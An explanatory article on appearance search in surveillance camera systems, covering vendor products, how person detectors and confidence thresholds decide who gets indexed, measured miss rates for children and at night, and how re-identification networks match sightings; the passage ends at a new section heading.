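# Appearance search across surveillance cameras and its dependence on person detection

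## What appearance search is

Appearance search is a feature of video surveillance software that finds sightings of a person across a network of cameras, given an example image or a description of their clothing, build or hair. Security staff and police use it to work out where somebody went, usually without knowing who the person is. Most searches run over recorded video, though several manufacturers now also offer alerts on new footage.

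Suppose a father tells the information desk at a shopping centre that he has lost his six-year-old daughter, who is wearing a yellow raincoat and was beside him at the toy shop fifteen minutes ago. An operator rewinds the recording from the camera outside the toy shop and finds the girl, with a box already drawn around her by the software. Without typing in a name, the operator clicks the box and searches for later appearances. The software shows thumbnails from other cameras, closest matches first, each with its camera and time. Several show a different child in yellow, but two show the girl, first at the foot of an escalator and then near the north entrance four minutes ago.

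The girl is invented, but Avigilon (2017), a Canadian maker of surveillance systems, describes the procedure in the operator guide to its video management software. The guide's own example is a man who leaves a bag at a ticketing counter. The operator clicks the "Classified Object" box and chooses to search forwards or backwards in time. Avigilon warns that the results may include other people in similar clothing, so the operator stars the correct matches. The software then uses the starred images as further examples and recalculates the list. Removing a wrong result hides it only until the same search is run again. In that version of the software, a single search covered at most one day of video.

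### The vocabulary

Most of the processing happens before anyone runs a search. As video comes in, software finds the people in the frames and draws a box around each one, which is called *person detection*. This includes *person classification*, the decision that the thing in the box is a person and not a vehicle, an animal or part of the background. The detector gives each label a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher when the image supports the label more strongly. Whoever configures the system sets a *threshold*, and the software discards boxes that score below it. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would keep a box around a child in the open that scores 0.62, but would discard the child's box a second later if it scores 0.41 because the child is half hidden behind a pushchair.

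The software then cuts out the part of the picture inside the box, which is called a *crop*. A *track* is the series of detections that follows one person through one camera's view, and a system need not keep every crop from it. A second program converts a crop into a *feature vector*, which vendors also call a signature. This is a list of numbers computed so that two images of the same person produce lists that are close together. The system compares images only by the distance between their lists, and no single number represents a trait such as "yellow" or "child".

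The software stores each feature vector in an *index* with its camera and time. When the operator clicks on the girl, the software sorts the other vectors in the index by their distance from the vector for her crop. It doesn't use the video until the operator opens a result, so a search through hours of footage from dozens of cameras can take seconds. Researchers call matching one person's images from different cameras *re-identification*. *Attribute search* uses labels, such as clothing colour, hair colour, age group or sex, and needs no example image. Vendors usually sell the two together, and "appearance search" here covers both.

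A search's *recall* is the share of true sightings that it finds. Suppose the centre's cameras filmed the girl ten times, and the results page holds thirty thumbnails, seven of them hers. The search has a recall of seven in ten, and the other twenty-three thumbnails are *false matches*. The operator can dismiss a false match at a glance, but nothing on the screen shows that a sighting is missing. For a detector, recall means the share of the people in view that it boxes.

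Operators can confuse the detector's confidence threshold with a second number, also called confidence. Avigilon's guide describes a slider for how closely a result must match the example images, with a default of 75 percent. This figure is a setting on a similarity scale and doesn't mean that three in four results show the right person. In the company's newer cloud product, Alta Video, the software leaves out weak matches unless the operator switches them on, according to Avigilon's *Search by appearance*, a manual page from July 2025. Both controls filter entries already in the index, whereas the detector's threshold determines who is indexed when the camera films the scene, perhaps days before anyone searches.

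### Face recognition, motion search and tracking

Face recognition compares a face with a stored set of known faces and usually attaches a name or watch-list entry to the person on camera. Appearance search does not have to identify the person. It uses the whole figure, so it can work when the person is seen from behind, is far away, or has their face covered. Avigilon treats the two as separate functions, and its face recognition requires a separate licence and a list of profiles or photos to match against (Avigilon, 2024).

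In practice, appearance search is less separate from face recognition and identification than the product names suggest. Motorola Solutions, which owns Avigilon, advertises in *Avigilon Appearance Search Technology* (2021) that the matching also uses facial characteristics, so it can recognise the same person after a change of clothes. Avigilon (2018) also announced Identity Search, which starts from the record of someone who holds an access card for the building. The company's 2020 data sheet describes going on from there to an appearance search across the whole site. Not using face recognition is therefore a different claim from not knowing who a person is, and only some products support both claims.

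Motion search is older and much cruder. The operator marks part of the picture, such as a doorway, and the software lists the moments when the pixels there changed. It will return the girl, but also a swinging door and a patch of moving sunlight. Verkada, an American company that sells cameras with cloud software, says its search started with motion, then added clothing colour and vehicle type, and then free text. Because motion search doesn't rely on labels, it finds a person the detector missed as readily as anyone else, provided the operator knows which camera to try and has the patience to go through the results.

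Tracking, in the narrow sense, stays within one camera's view. The software links the box around a person in one frame to the box in the next, which it can do mostly because a person cannot move far in a fraction of a second. The track ends when the girl walks out of the picture. The next camera may pick her up two minutes later, from another angle and in different light, and her last position is then little help in telling which of the children in view she is. Appearance search fills that gap by comparing how people look. Users want it for tracing a person's route. Avigilon's *Alta Video Face search* (2024) lists finding out where a person entered and left the premises, and which way they went in between, as a common purpose.

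### What an installation consists of

A typical system has cameras, a recorder that stores their video, and video management software that staff use to watch live video, play back recordings and run searches. It also has analytics, the programs that detect and classify people and compute the feature vectors. These can run in the camera, on a server in the building, in the cloud, or in a combination of these places. Verkada splits the work between processors in its cameras and rented cloud computers. Avigilon usually runs the analytics in the camera and the search on the recorder. For customers who own other makers' cameras, it sells a recorder that runs the analytics itself.

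The scale of these systems varies widely. Avigilon's 2020 data sheet lists capacities of more than 300 cameras per server and more than 10,000 per site, depending on hardware, and includes appearance search only in the most expensive of three software editions. The search required a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, which was modest even then. In *Avigilon Appearance Search*, a discussion among installers on the website of the surveillance trade publication IPVM, one contributor reported running the search without trouble on servers with 150 cameras.

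An appearance search returns results only from cameras that have the analytics and have the feature switched on, according to Avigilon's guide. Installers on IPVM listed several models, including mini domes and fisheye cameras, that recorded video but lacked the analytics at the time. According to Avigilon's *Search tool*, a manual page from February 2026, a search in Alta Video uses descriptive data held on the camera or on the local device that connects it. It finds nothing in footage that exists only as a cloud backup, although someone can still watch that footage.

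### The main products

This kind of search takes its common name from Avigilon Appearance Search, which the company was advertising by 2016 with a button marked "Find this person". Motorola Solutions owns Avigilon and sells the function in two product lines. The 2026 manual for the cloud line lists search by description, by uploaded image and by similarity to a chosen clip, with face search as a further option. Operators can also turn a finished search into a rule that raises an alert the next time something similar appears.

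BriefCam is video analytics software that is now part of the product range of Milestone Systems, which makes video management software. In a brochure submitted to a public tender in Moldova, BriefCam claims "market leading accuracy" for detection, classification, appearance similarity and face matching. In March, Milestone Systems (2026) announced a new BriefCam analytics engine and promised plain-language search across its products by the end of 2026, with a version through BriefCam for sites that keep their systems off the internet.

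Verkada added search by photograph in November 2024. In *Expanding AI-Powered Search with Reverse Image Analysis* (2024), the company stresses that the function does not rely on face recognition, which Verkada also sells, and so works on people whose faces the camera did not catch. A customer can also upload a picture of a bag to look for whoever carried it. Verkada's current overview, *AI-Powered Search and Alerts*, also promises to show a person's journey across all of a customer's cameras on one map with a timeline.

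Veritone, an American AI company, released Veritone Track in October 2022 under the name Tracker. It presented the product as a way to follow people and objects through video without face recognition or other biometrics that would reveal who they are. Track has its technical roots in re-identification. Biometric Update's *Veritone buys Vision Semantics, gets Deloitte nod for growth* reported that it builds on a tool from Vision Semantics, a company that Veritone bought. Track analyses video files that investigators have gathered, so it does not need its own camera network. Intel's brief on its partnership with Veritone describes Track as support for human decisions that "does not perform automated identification or enforcement". Biometric Update reported in 2025 that its users include federal prosecutors in the United States.

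Flock FreeForm is the newest of the five. Flock Safety, known mainly for its number plate readers, introduced it in February 2025 in *The Future of Investigations*, a post about evidence from vehicles. An officer types a description such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" into a text box, according to Flock's current product page, *Flock FreeForm*. The search covers the customer's own video feeds and any that other agencies, businesses and neighbours have agreed to share. Flock says that FreeForm doesn't use face recognition, and that it searches for people only on video cameras, not on plate readers. Police have used it to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*.

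All of this comes from vendors, whose pages are good evidence of which features an operator can use but much weaker evidence of how often a search finds the right person. "Without face recognition" describes only the method of matching. A system that follows one person past forty cameras by coat and gait can still reveal a great deal about that person's day before anyone learns their name.

### When a person does not count as a person

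Several makers' descriptions of their products indicate that appearance search covers only what the software has already detected. An Avigilon operator starts from a box around an object that the software has already classified. Veritone first finds "human-like objects" in the frame and then compares them for similarity. According to a footnote in Verkada's announcement of photo search, results come from "hyperzooms", enlarged sections of a frame that contain only a person or a vehicle. A suitcase in an uploaded picture therefore turns up only if somebody is holding it or a vehicle is carrying it. Verkada also warns in its setup guide that if a customer turns off the analytics for people, a search will return nothing from the history of people.

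Alta Video offers a partial way round this. Besides "Person", "Vehicle" and "Face", the operator can choose "Any object", which covers everything the software has detected. This search could still find a child whom the software detected but mislabelled, though not one it failed to detect.

Suppose the girl leaves the shopping centre past a camera at the north entrance, and the detector's score for her stays below the threshold for the few seconds she is in view. The recorder still stores the video, and anyone who plays it back will see a small girl in a yellow raincoat walking out of the door, but the index has no entry for her there. The operator's list ends at the escalator, and because the software reports no error, the operator would naturally conclude that she is still inside the building.

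When the system fails to detect a person, the effect on a search depends on how detectors decide what counts as a person, how often they miss people under ordinary conditions, and how much of the loss later steps can repair. It also matters whether someone can cause the miss on purpose, since a person who wants to stay out of the index may be a thief or a woman avoiding a former husband who works in the control room.

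## How a camera decides that an object is a person

*System and method for appearance search* (Butt, Chau and colleagues, 2021), an Avigilon patent, describes one way to detect a person in video and add them to a search index, starting from the first moving pixels. The camera has a weak processor but has access to uncompressed video. The server has a graphics card, but it would have to decode every camera's stream before it could analyse whole frames, which the inventors considered too demanding with many cameras. The camera therefore makes a rough decision about which objects are people and sends only those crops to the server.

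### From moving pixels to a label

The camera starts by separating the foreground, meaning things that are moving or moved a little earlier, from the stationary background. An older patent, *Searching recorded video*, describes a common way to do this using a statistical model of how each pixel normally looks. In the simplest version, the software keeps an average value μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel, and treats a new value x as foreground when |x − μ| exceeds a few times σ. If a pixel showing a floor tile usually has a value of about 120, give or take 5, a value of 200 means that something is in front of the tile. A pixel where a branch sways across the sky has two normal values, so the patent starts with a mixture of several distributions, each with its own average and standard deviation, and then uses only the most probable one to keep up with live video. It also describes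 removing shadows and reflections, which would otherwise count as objects.

Person detection needs contrast between the person and the background. Avigilon (2022) warns in its site design guide that the analytics may give poor results for, for example, somebody in white clothes walking through snow.

Next, the camera groups neighbouring foreground pixels into patches, ignores those below a minimum size, and draws a box around each of the others. At this stage a box could hold anything that moves. Two people walking hand in hand may well form a single patch and share one box.

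A classifier then labels the contents of the box as a person, a vehicle or an animal, with a confidence score. It processes only the inside of the box, one frame at a time, which saves computation. Single frames are unreliable, though, so a second module averages the results over the time that the object has been in view. Suppose the girl in the raincoat scores 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.75 as a person in five successive frames, with the fourth score low because she is passing behind a pushchair. Her average is 0.60, so the low score has little effect. The module can also use evidence that no single frame contains, such as the way a person walks, the movement of a cyclist's legs, or whether the object's path is smooth or erratic.

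An object's class stays "unknown" until the classifier has seen it often enough. The inventors also suggest requiring more evidence to assign a class than to keep it. To use made-up numbers, the camera might need an average of 0.6 to label an unknown object a person, and remove the label only if the average falls below 0.4. This is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. It favours people the camera has already recognised and works against those briefly in view, who can leave the picture before the camera has collected enough good frames of them. In its guide, Avigilon asks installers to aim cameras so that moving objects stay in view for at least two seconds. For the older H4A cameras, it recommends five seconds and warns that an object entering from behind the camera may take up to four seconds to classify.

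### Choosing one picture from many

A person who spends twenty seconds in front of a camera recording 15 frames a second appears in 300 frames. Computing a feature vector for each would take too much computation, so the camera in the patent follows the person from frame to frame and keeps the ten crops with the highest confidence scores. When the person leaves the picture or the software loses track of them, the camera sends the server whichever of those crops has the most foreground pixels, which is usually the largest and clearest view. The patent also describes keeping five or twenty crops, sending a second crop chosen by confidence, and choosing crops at regular intervals without waiting for the track to end.

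The patent also describes an optional height check. Over time, the camera learns where heads and feet normally appear and uses this to estimate how tall a person should look at each spot. It can then discard crops that are the wrong size for their position, even those with high scores. This should remove many false detections, but it could also count against a small child where the camera has mostly seen adults, depending on how much deviation it tolerates. The patent gives no figure for that tolerance. Avigilon's cameras have a "Self-Learning" feature that seems related. It adapts to a scene from about 200 confident detections, and the company tells customers to switch it off where people move at different heights, such as on mall stairs and escalators.

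Tracks also break often. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers in a Montreal car park from a pole four metres high and ran three tracking programs on the output of five detectors. One video contained 35 true tracks. The combination with the best overall score produced 451, and the others produced between 407 and 1,543. In a second video with 17 true tracks, the best combination produced 34. Under the patent's scheme, each break would end one list of crops and start another, so a person whose track breaks would mostly gain extra entries in the index. Breaks do harm when the fragments are so short that all of them stay classified as "unknown".

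### Two places where a person can drop out

The camera may forward only objects that it has classed as human. In that case, it sends no crop of the girl if it labels her a vehicle or unknown. The first claim of *System and method for appearance search* (Butt, Chau and colleagues, 2020), the parent of the 2021 patent, covers a system in which a learning program in the camera identifies objects and the server computes signatures for them.

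The server can also reject a crop that the camera has sent. A larger neural network there checks the crop for people again, and if it finds none, the server makes no feature vector. If it finds one person, it trims the crop to fit and passes it on. If it finds two or more, one version of the design makes a separate entry for each person, while another keeps only the person nearest the centre of the original object. If the camera had put the girl and her father in one box, the second version could index him and leave her out.

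In the patent, when the camera's confidence that an object is human is relatively low, for example 50 percent, the camera sends the server a larger crop that includes some of the surroundings. This *padded* crop might have twice the area of the box, though the patent's range is from 10 to 1,000 percent larger. The extra pixels let the server's network recover a part of the body that the camera cut off, or separate a person from whatever they are standing next to. If a girl behind a pushchair scored 0.41, the server would receive a picture of her, the pushchair and perhaps the adult pushing it, and would have a better chance of finding her.

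In one version, crops that score 50 percent or more skip the server's check, so a coat stand that the camera confidently mistakes for a person goes straight into the index. In other versions, the server checks every crop if it has the capacity, or lets some padded crops through unchecked when it is busy. The server can only confirm a person whom the camera has boxed, tentatively classed as human and sent, so it misses anyone who never stood out from the background and anyone whom a camera that forwards only humans has classed as something else.

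### From the patent to the product

A company may sell something different from what its patent describes. Butt and colleagues call their description "non-limiting" and list alternatives at nearly every step, including running the camera's share of the work on a server. Avigilon's own documents are better evidence of what customers have, and they broadly agree with the patent. According to the site guide, Appearance Search uses the mode in which cameras detect and classify objects such as people and vehicles.

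The guide says H4A cameras are designed to detect moving objects, while the later H5A cameras are designed to detect stationary and moving objects within fractions of a second. The H5A cameras therefore probably don't wait for motion to pick out people. Even so, Avigilon's help page *Classified Object Detection* gives the same general installation guidelines for most cameras of both generations. Other makers still describe their products in terms of movement. Axis, a Swedish camera manufacturer, says in the manual for its Object Analytics software that it detects, classifies and counts moving objects, specifically humans or vehicles.

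### Detectors that search the whole frame

Most detectors in current research take a whole image, without a background model, and return a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. They can therefore find a person asleep on a bench, but they can also mistake a life-size poster for a person. *Two-stage* detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each one. *One-stage* detectors, including the widely used YOLO family, locate and classify objects in a single pass over the image, which is faster but has traditionally been somewhat less accurate. Both kinds tend to produce several overlapping boxes for the same person, so most versions keep the highest-scoring box and delete others that overlap it heavily. In a crowd, this step can delete the correct box for someone standing close behind another person.

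DETR and its successors use a *transformer*, a type of network in which each part of the input can use information from every other part. They have a fixed number of slots, each trained to output either one box or "no object", which leaves no duplicates to delete. Some later models combine the two approaches, such as YOLOv12, from 2025, which builds the transformer's attention mechanism into the YOLO design.

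To measure any of these, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, or IoU, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the hand-drawn box around the girl is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Most tests require at least 0.5, so this counts as a detection. If the box is 15 pixels off, the IoU is about 0.45, and the test records both a miss and a false detection. The *miss rate* is the share of hand-drawn boxes with no match, and recall is the share with one. A published miss rate can therefore be a little higher than the share of people a search would lose, because a badly placed box still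 produces a crop with most of a child in it.

The confidence threshold has a much larger effect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed from cars in 31 European cities, excluding anyone less than about 60 pixels tall. The table gives the percentage of people that seven of the detectors missed, first counting every box and then only boxes that score above a threshold.

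| Detector | Every box | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 51.3 |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| ALFNet | 7.2 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 60.6 |
| CSP | 12.6 | 25.1 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| MGAN | 15.1 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |

YOLOv12-X, the larger of the two YOLO models, missed five times as many people at a threshold of 0.5 as it did when the researchers counted all its boxes, so in most of those cases it had found the person but scored them too low. The columns also show that a score of 0.5 means different things for different detectors, and the meaning of a score can change when a detector is retrained. When the researchers trained the smaller YOLO model further on pedestrian images, it missed fewer people with every box counted (3.4 percent instead of 5.9) but more at a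 threshold of 0.25 (22.9 instead of 19.8). A supplier that updates a detector and keeps the old threshold could make the search worse without noticing.

A low threshold also produces more false detections, which the table does not show. With no threshold, a detector may return hundreds of boxes per image, most of them around background. *Precision* is the share of boxes that contain a person, and it usually falls as recall rises.

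Whether false detections or missed ones matter more depends on the use. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) argues for prioritizing recall in a device that warns blind or distracted pedestrians about obstacles, since a false alert is a nuisance but the user may walk into a missed obstacle. Similar reasoning applies to an appearance search, because operators can dismiss a false match but never see a missing one.

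By that reasoning, the search should use a low threshold. But the mode that feeds Avigilon's search also triggers its alarms, and guards soon learn to ignore alarms that go off for things like blowing plastic bags. The guide therefore covers the prevention of false alarms at length, including the self-learning feature and a procedure for operators to mark wrong labels. Some older cameras have a high-sensitivity outdoor mode, but the guide tells customers to enable Appearance Search only in two other modes. A system could avoid the conflict by storing low-scoring boxes for searches and applying a strict threshold to alarms. The patent's fallback for low-confidence objects partly does this.

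### What detectors miss under ordinary conditions

The figures in this part come from research detectors tested mostly on images from car-mounted cameras, which film people from a lower height than ceiling cameras do. These figures show which conditions cause misses, but they are a poor guide to the miss rate in any particular shop.

Detectors do well under easy conditions but still miss some people. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) reports a test of a general detector indoors, in controlled light, with about 120 encounters per type of object. For people, recall was 0.91 and precision 0.94, so the detector missed roughly one standing person in eleven.

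Distance matters because a person farther from the camera covers fewer pixels. Avigilon recommends 24 to 36 pixels per metre for detecting people and 72 for Appearance Search, so at some distances a camera may draw a box around somebody but record too little detail for a good match. In the Montreal tests, people whose boxes covered less than 32 × 32 pixels were much harder to detect. Faster R-CNN's average recall was 21.9 percent for these people and 59.5 percent for those with large boxes. The original DETR found almost none of them (0.3 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for large boxes). All these figures are lower than they would be at the usual overlap requirement of 0.5, because they also average in results at stricter requirements.

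*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared eight detectors on street images from Europe and the United States and found that the average miss rate for adults rose from 18.8 percent by day to 37.7 percent at night. The increase varied widely between detectors. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 4.5 to 6.8 percent, while that of PRNet, a detector designed for partly hidden pedestrians, rose from 34.8 to 72.6 percent. Avigilon asks for at least 8 lux on the person, roughly the light of a street lamp. Its guide warns that cameras relying on their built-in infrared lamps detect people at much shorter range, and that infrared can blur outlines.

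Hidden legs caused the largest losses in the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate averaged 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and nose. For YOLOv12-X, it was 32.9 points higher when the left ankle was hidden. These effects overlap, since a person with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee too. On a street, a parked car typically hides a pedestrian's legs, and in a shop it would be a counter in front of a customer or a pushchair in front of a child. Avigilon says that indoors its cameras may detect a person as long as the head and shoulders are visible, and one of its modes is meant for rooms full of chairs and desks. Training on such scenes may well help, but the results for general detectors are a reason to test the claim on site.

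People in a crowd block each other from view, and their detection boxes overlap. Avigilon advises customers to minimise the use of analytics in crowded areas because the system may miss people who are hidden. It suggests pointing several cameras at individual junctions and exits instead.

Posture had a smaller effect. Detectors missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by 6.8 percentage points on average and 12.1 for YOLOv12-X. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). The differences remained among people taller than 110 pixels, so small size doesn't explain them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not measure detection of people lying down or crawling, and Avigilon advises in its guide that people in view should be walking upright.

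A camera's position alone can cause it to miss people. According to Axis' *Solution overview*, classification is difficult when a camera looks straight down. Avigilon's H5A fisheye camera, which hangs flat from the ceiling, has an analytics blind spot in the middle 20 percent of its view, and the software can't detect people who stop there until they move out of it.

The evidence on wheelchair users is encouraging but very limited. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors to distinguish nine groups, including people with canes, walkers and wheelchairs. They scored each group by *average precision*, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. YOLOX, the best detector overall, scored 88.9 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66.2 for pedestrians without aids and 16.2 for people with canes. The low score for canes mainly reflects confusion with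 ordinary pedestrians, which would do no harm in a search because both count as people. But the detectors had trained on wheelchairs in the same car park, and the volunteers were graduate students acting the parts. The test therefore doesn't measure how often an off-the-shelf detector, which may have had few wheelchairs in its training data, fails to label their users as people.

All these miss rates are for single images, so they overstate how many people a surveillance camera misses altogether. A child who takes three seconds to cross the view appears in 45 frames at 15 frames per second, and a detector that missed her in 40 percent of frames at random would almost certainly find her in some of them. The size of the overstatement depends on the site, because the same pushchair, dark corner or distance can cause misses in one frame after another. A system that needs a good average across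 frames before it calls anything a person may then miss her even if she is clear in a few of them.

### Differences by sex, skin tone and age

In the study by Li and colleagues, two annotators marked sex and age in four sets of street images, using only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. The eight detectors missed an average of 20.3 percent of men and 21.5 percent of women, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was almost no gap by day, but at night the detectors missed 33.2 percent of men and 36.6 percent of women, and six of the eight did significantly worse on women.

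Results on skin tone conflict. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 30.2 percent for light-skinned and 29.7 percent for dark-skinned people in one American image set, which included only 789 dark-skinned people. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that found 2.8 percent lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light.

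A newer resource is FHIBE, a collection of photographs for testing bias that the electronics company Sony released in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia. *FHIBE* reports that models tended to do better on young adults and lighter-skinned people, with results varying by model and task. That finding covers face recognition and other tasks as well as person detection. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that a particular detector is neutral, or guessing which groups it detects less well.

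The gap for children is much larger and more consistent. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors did clearly worse on children. In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate was 43.9 percent for children and 23.8 percent for adults. The best detectors had the widest gap in relative terms, with Faster R-CNN missing 5.2 percent of adults and 26.1 percent of children. The miss rate was higher for children in all 32 combinations of detector and image set, and the difference was significant in 30. At night the average miss rate for children reached 63.2 percent, although the one set taken entirely at night contained only 68 children.

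Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children mainly because of their size, since both children and undetected people tended to have small bounding boxes. A shortage of training examples may also contribute. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, about 3 percent, were children, and if the training images have a similar mix, the detectors were trained on few examples of children.

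Size also limits what the software can record about a child it has found. According to BriefCam's *What are the minimum pixel requirements*, an object must measure at least 32 by 12 pixels to be classed as a person, and 64 by 32 to be classed as a man, woman or child or to receive attributes such as clothing. At 36 pixels per metre, a man 1.80 metres tall is about 65 pixels high, just enough for the full set of labels if he is also at least 32 pixels wide. A girl 1.15 metres tall standing beside him is about 41 pixels high. Software with these limits could index her as a person, but a search for a child in a yellow raincoat would not return her.

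## How sightings from different cameras are linked

Once the software has accepted a crop as showing a person, a neural network turns it into the feature vector used to link it to other sightings. Butt and colleagues use a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small filters to every part of the picture. Their example vector has 48 numbers. Longer vectors generally allow more accurate matching but take more computation to produce and compare.

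At four bytes per number, such a vector takes up 192 bytes, so a million sightings would need less than 200 megabytes. The system can then delete the crop. Each index entry also holds the time, frame number and box position, so the software can cut the same picture out of the recording again when it needs a thumbnail.

### Training on pairs

The developer feeds the network pairs of crops, each labelled as the same person or two different people, and adjusts its internal settings until the vectors are close together for the same person and far apart for different people. Butt and colleagues mention training sets with millions of pairs. Researchers call this a *Siamese network* because two copies of the network with identical settings each process one crop of the pair.

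The adjustments aim to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the network gets the pairs wrong. Avigilon's patent uses the *contrastive loss*, which *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) credits to a 2006 paper by Hadsell and colleagues. For one pair of crops whose vectors are a distance d apart, *Generalized Contrastive Optimization of Siamese Networks for Place Recognition* (2021) gives it in this form:

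L = ½ · y · d² + ½ · (1 − y) · max(m − d, 0)²

Here y is 1 if the crops show the same person and 0 if they show different people, and m is the *margin*, a distance that the developer chooses in advance. (Some papers swap the two labels.)

For two crops of the same person, the right-hand term is zero and the loss is half the squared distance. Training therefore pulls the two vectors together, more strongly the farther apart they are. For two different people, the left-hand term is zero. The right-hand term is positive only while the vectors are closer than the margin, so training pushes them apart until they reach it. With a margin of 1, two crops of the same girl at a distance of 0.6 produce a loss of 0.18. Crops of two different girls produce a loss of 0.08 at that distance and zero at a distance of 1.1.

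The network needs both terms because, with only the left-hand one, it could reach a loss of zero by giving every crop the same vector. With the margin, people who are already easy to tell apart, such as a man in a suit and a child in a raincoat, add nothing to the loss.

The choice of pairs also determines which differences the network learns to ignore. If the training set contains many people filmed from the front by one camera and from behind by another, angle and lighting will matter less. If each person wears the same clothes in every picture, clothing remains the easiest clue, and the network will rely on it heavily.

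Many research models instead use a *triplet loss*, often together with a loss for identifying the correct person in the training set. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) gives the triplet loss as max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α), where d is distance, a and p are different crops of the same person, and n is a crop of somebody else. The loss is zero when n is farther from a than p is by at least α. It constrains the difference between the two distances but not their absolute size, so a single similarity cut-off may suit some people in the index better than others.

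In the main version of Avigilon's design, the network's settings stay fixed once the system is in use. The patent also describes a version that keeps adjusting them based on the images operators select. That version would learn from the customer's own cameras, but also from any images operators selected by mistake.

### Distance and similarity

The software scales every feature vector to a length of 1, meaning that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Only the direction of a vector then carries information. For two such vectors a and b, the squared distance follows from multiplying out the brackets:

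|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2 − 2 cos θ

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle θ between them, known as the *cosine similarity*. A higher cosine between such vectors always means a shorter distance, so ranking by highest cosine or shortest distance gives the same list.

If vectors had only two numbers, the girl's crop from outside the toy shop might give (0.6, 0.8), her crop at the escalator (0.8, 0.6), and a crop of another child in yellow (0.96, 0.28). The cosine similarity between the girl's two crops is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08 and the distance is about 0.28. Direct calculation also gives a squared distance of (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08. Between the girl's first crop and the other child's, the cosine similarity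 is 0.80, the squared distance is 0.40 and the distance is about 0.63.

Operators see the distance converted to a percentage. Butt and colleagues don't give their formula. Balasubramanian subtracts the distance from 1, which here would give 72 percent for the girl at the escalator and 37 percent for the other child. With the patent's example cut-off of 70 percent, the search would return the girl and leave out the other child. For searches forwards or backwards in time, the example cut-off is 80 percent, which would also exclude the girl's second sighting.

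### Comparing the query with the index

The simplest search compares the query's vector with every other vector from the period the operator has chosen. For a million entries of 48 numbers, this takes 48 million multiplications, which a current processor completes in a fraction of a second. This *exact* search returns every vector that passes the cut-off.

For long periods or very large sites, the patent describes an *approximate* search, which picks out probable matches without examining every entry. One method is *hashing*, which converts vectors into codes that similar vectors tend to share, so the software checks only entries with matching codes. This is faster, but Butt and colleagues acknowledge that it may introduce false negatives. The search could therefore skip a good crop of the girl even though it is in the index, and the operator could not tell this from a sighting that the camera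 missed.

### The operator's loop

The search lists the most similar person first. One sentence in the patent gives the order as descending distance, which would put the least similar person first, but an earlier passage gives the correct order.

In the Motorola Solutions patent *System and Method for Improving Speed of Similarity Based Searches* (2023), Alcock, Kedarisetti and Venetianer describe a results page for appearance search. Thumbnails appear in rows, with the best match at the top left, and a slider sets the minimum similarity. A video player shows the recording behind the selected thumbnail, so the operator can check a doubtful match by watching how the person moves or who they are with. Below is a chart with time along the bottom and a row for each camera, where the software marks the sightings the operator has confirmed.

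Once the operator has starred the correct thumbnails, a "Refine Search" button starts a new search from all of them and merges the results. The operator can repeat this any number of times. Searching with dozens of images takes a lot of computation, so above a set number of images the software groups similar vectors and uses one from each group, for example one from a picture that shows the face.

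The loop helps because a single crop shows a person from only one side. *Dissecting Person Re-identification from the Viewpoint of Viewpoint* (2018) tested searches in which the images to be searched included no pictures of the person from the same angle as the query. The top results were mostly other people seen from that angle, who ranked above true matches from other angles even when their clothes or bags were clearly different from the person's. If the toy shop camera filmed the girl from the front, its crop may be a poor query for cameras that see people from behind. Once the operator has found and starred a back view, the next search has a query that suits those cameras.

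If the operator stars the other child in yellow by mistake, the next round will likewise bring up more pictures of that child, and the growing number of consistent results will look like confirmation.

An operator can rebuild a person's route by repeating the search forwards or backwards in time. The first search starts from the time when the camera took the query image. When the operator confirms a later sighting, the next search uses that crop as its query and its time as the new starting point. Starting from the toy shop, the operator would find the person at the escalator and then at the north entrance. Each step forward discards everything before the latest confirmed sighting, which shortens the list, but a mistaken confirmation can also remove genuine sightings from the minutes before it. A backward search works in the same way and can, for instance, lead from an unattended bag to the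 person who left it.

### Attributes, faces and free text

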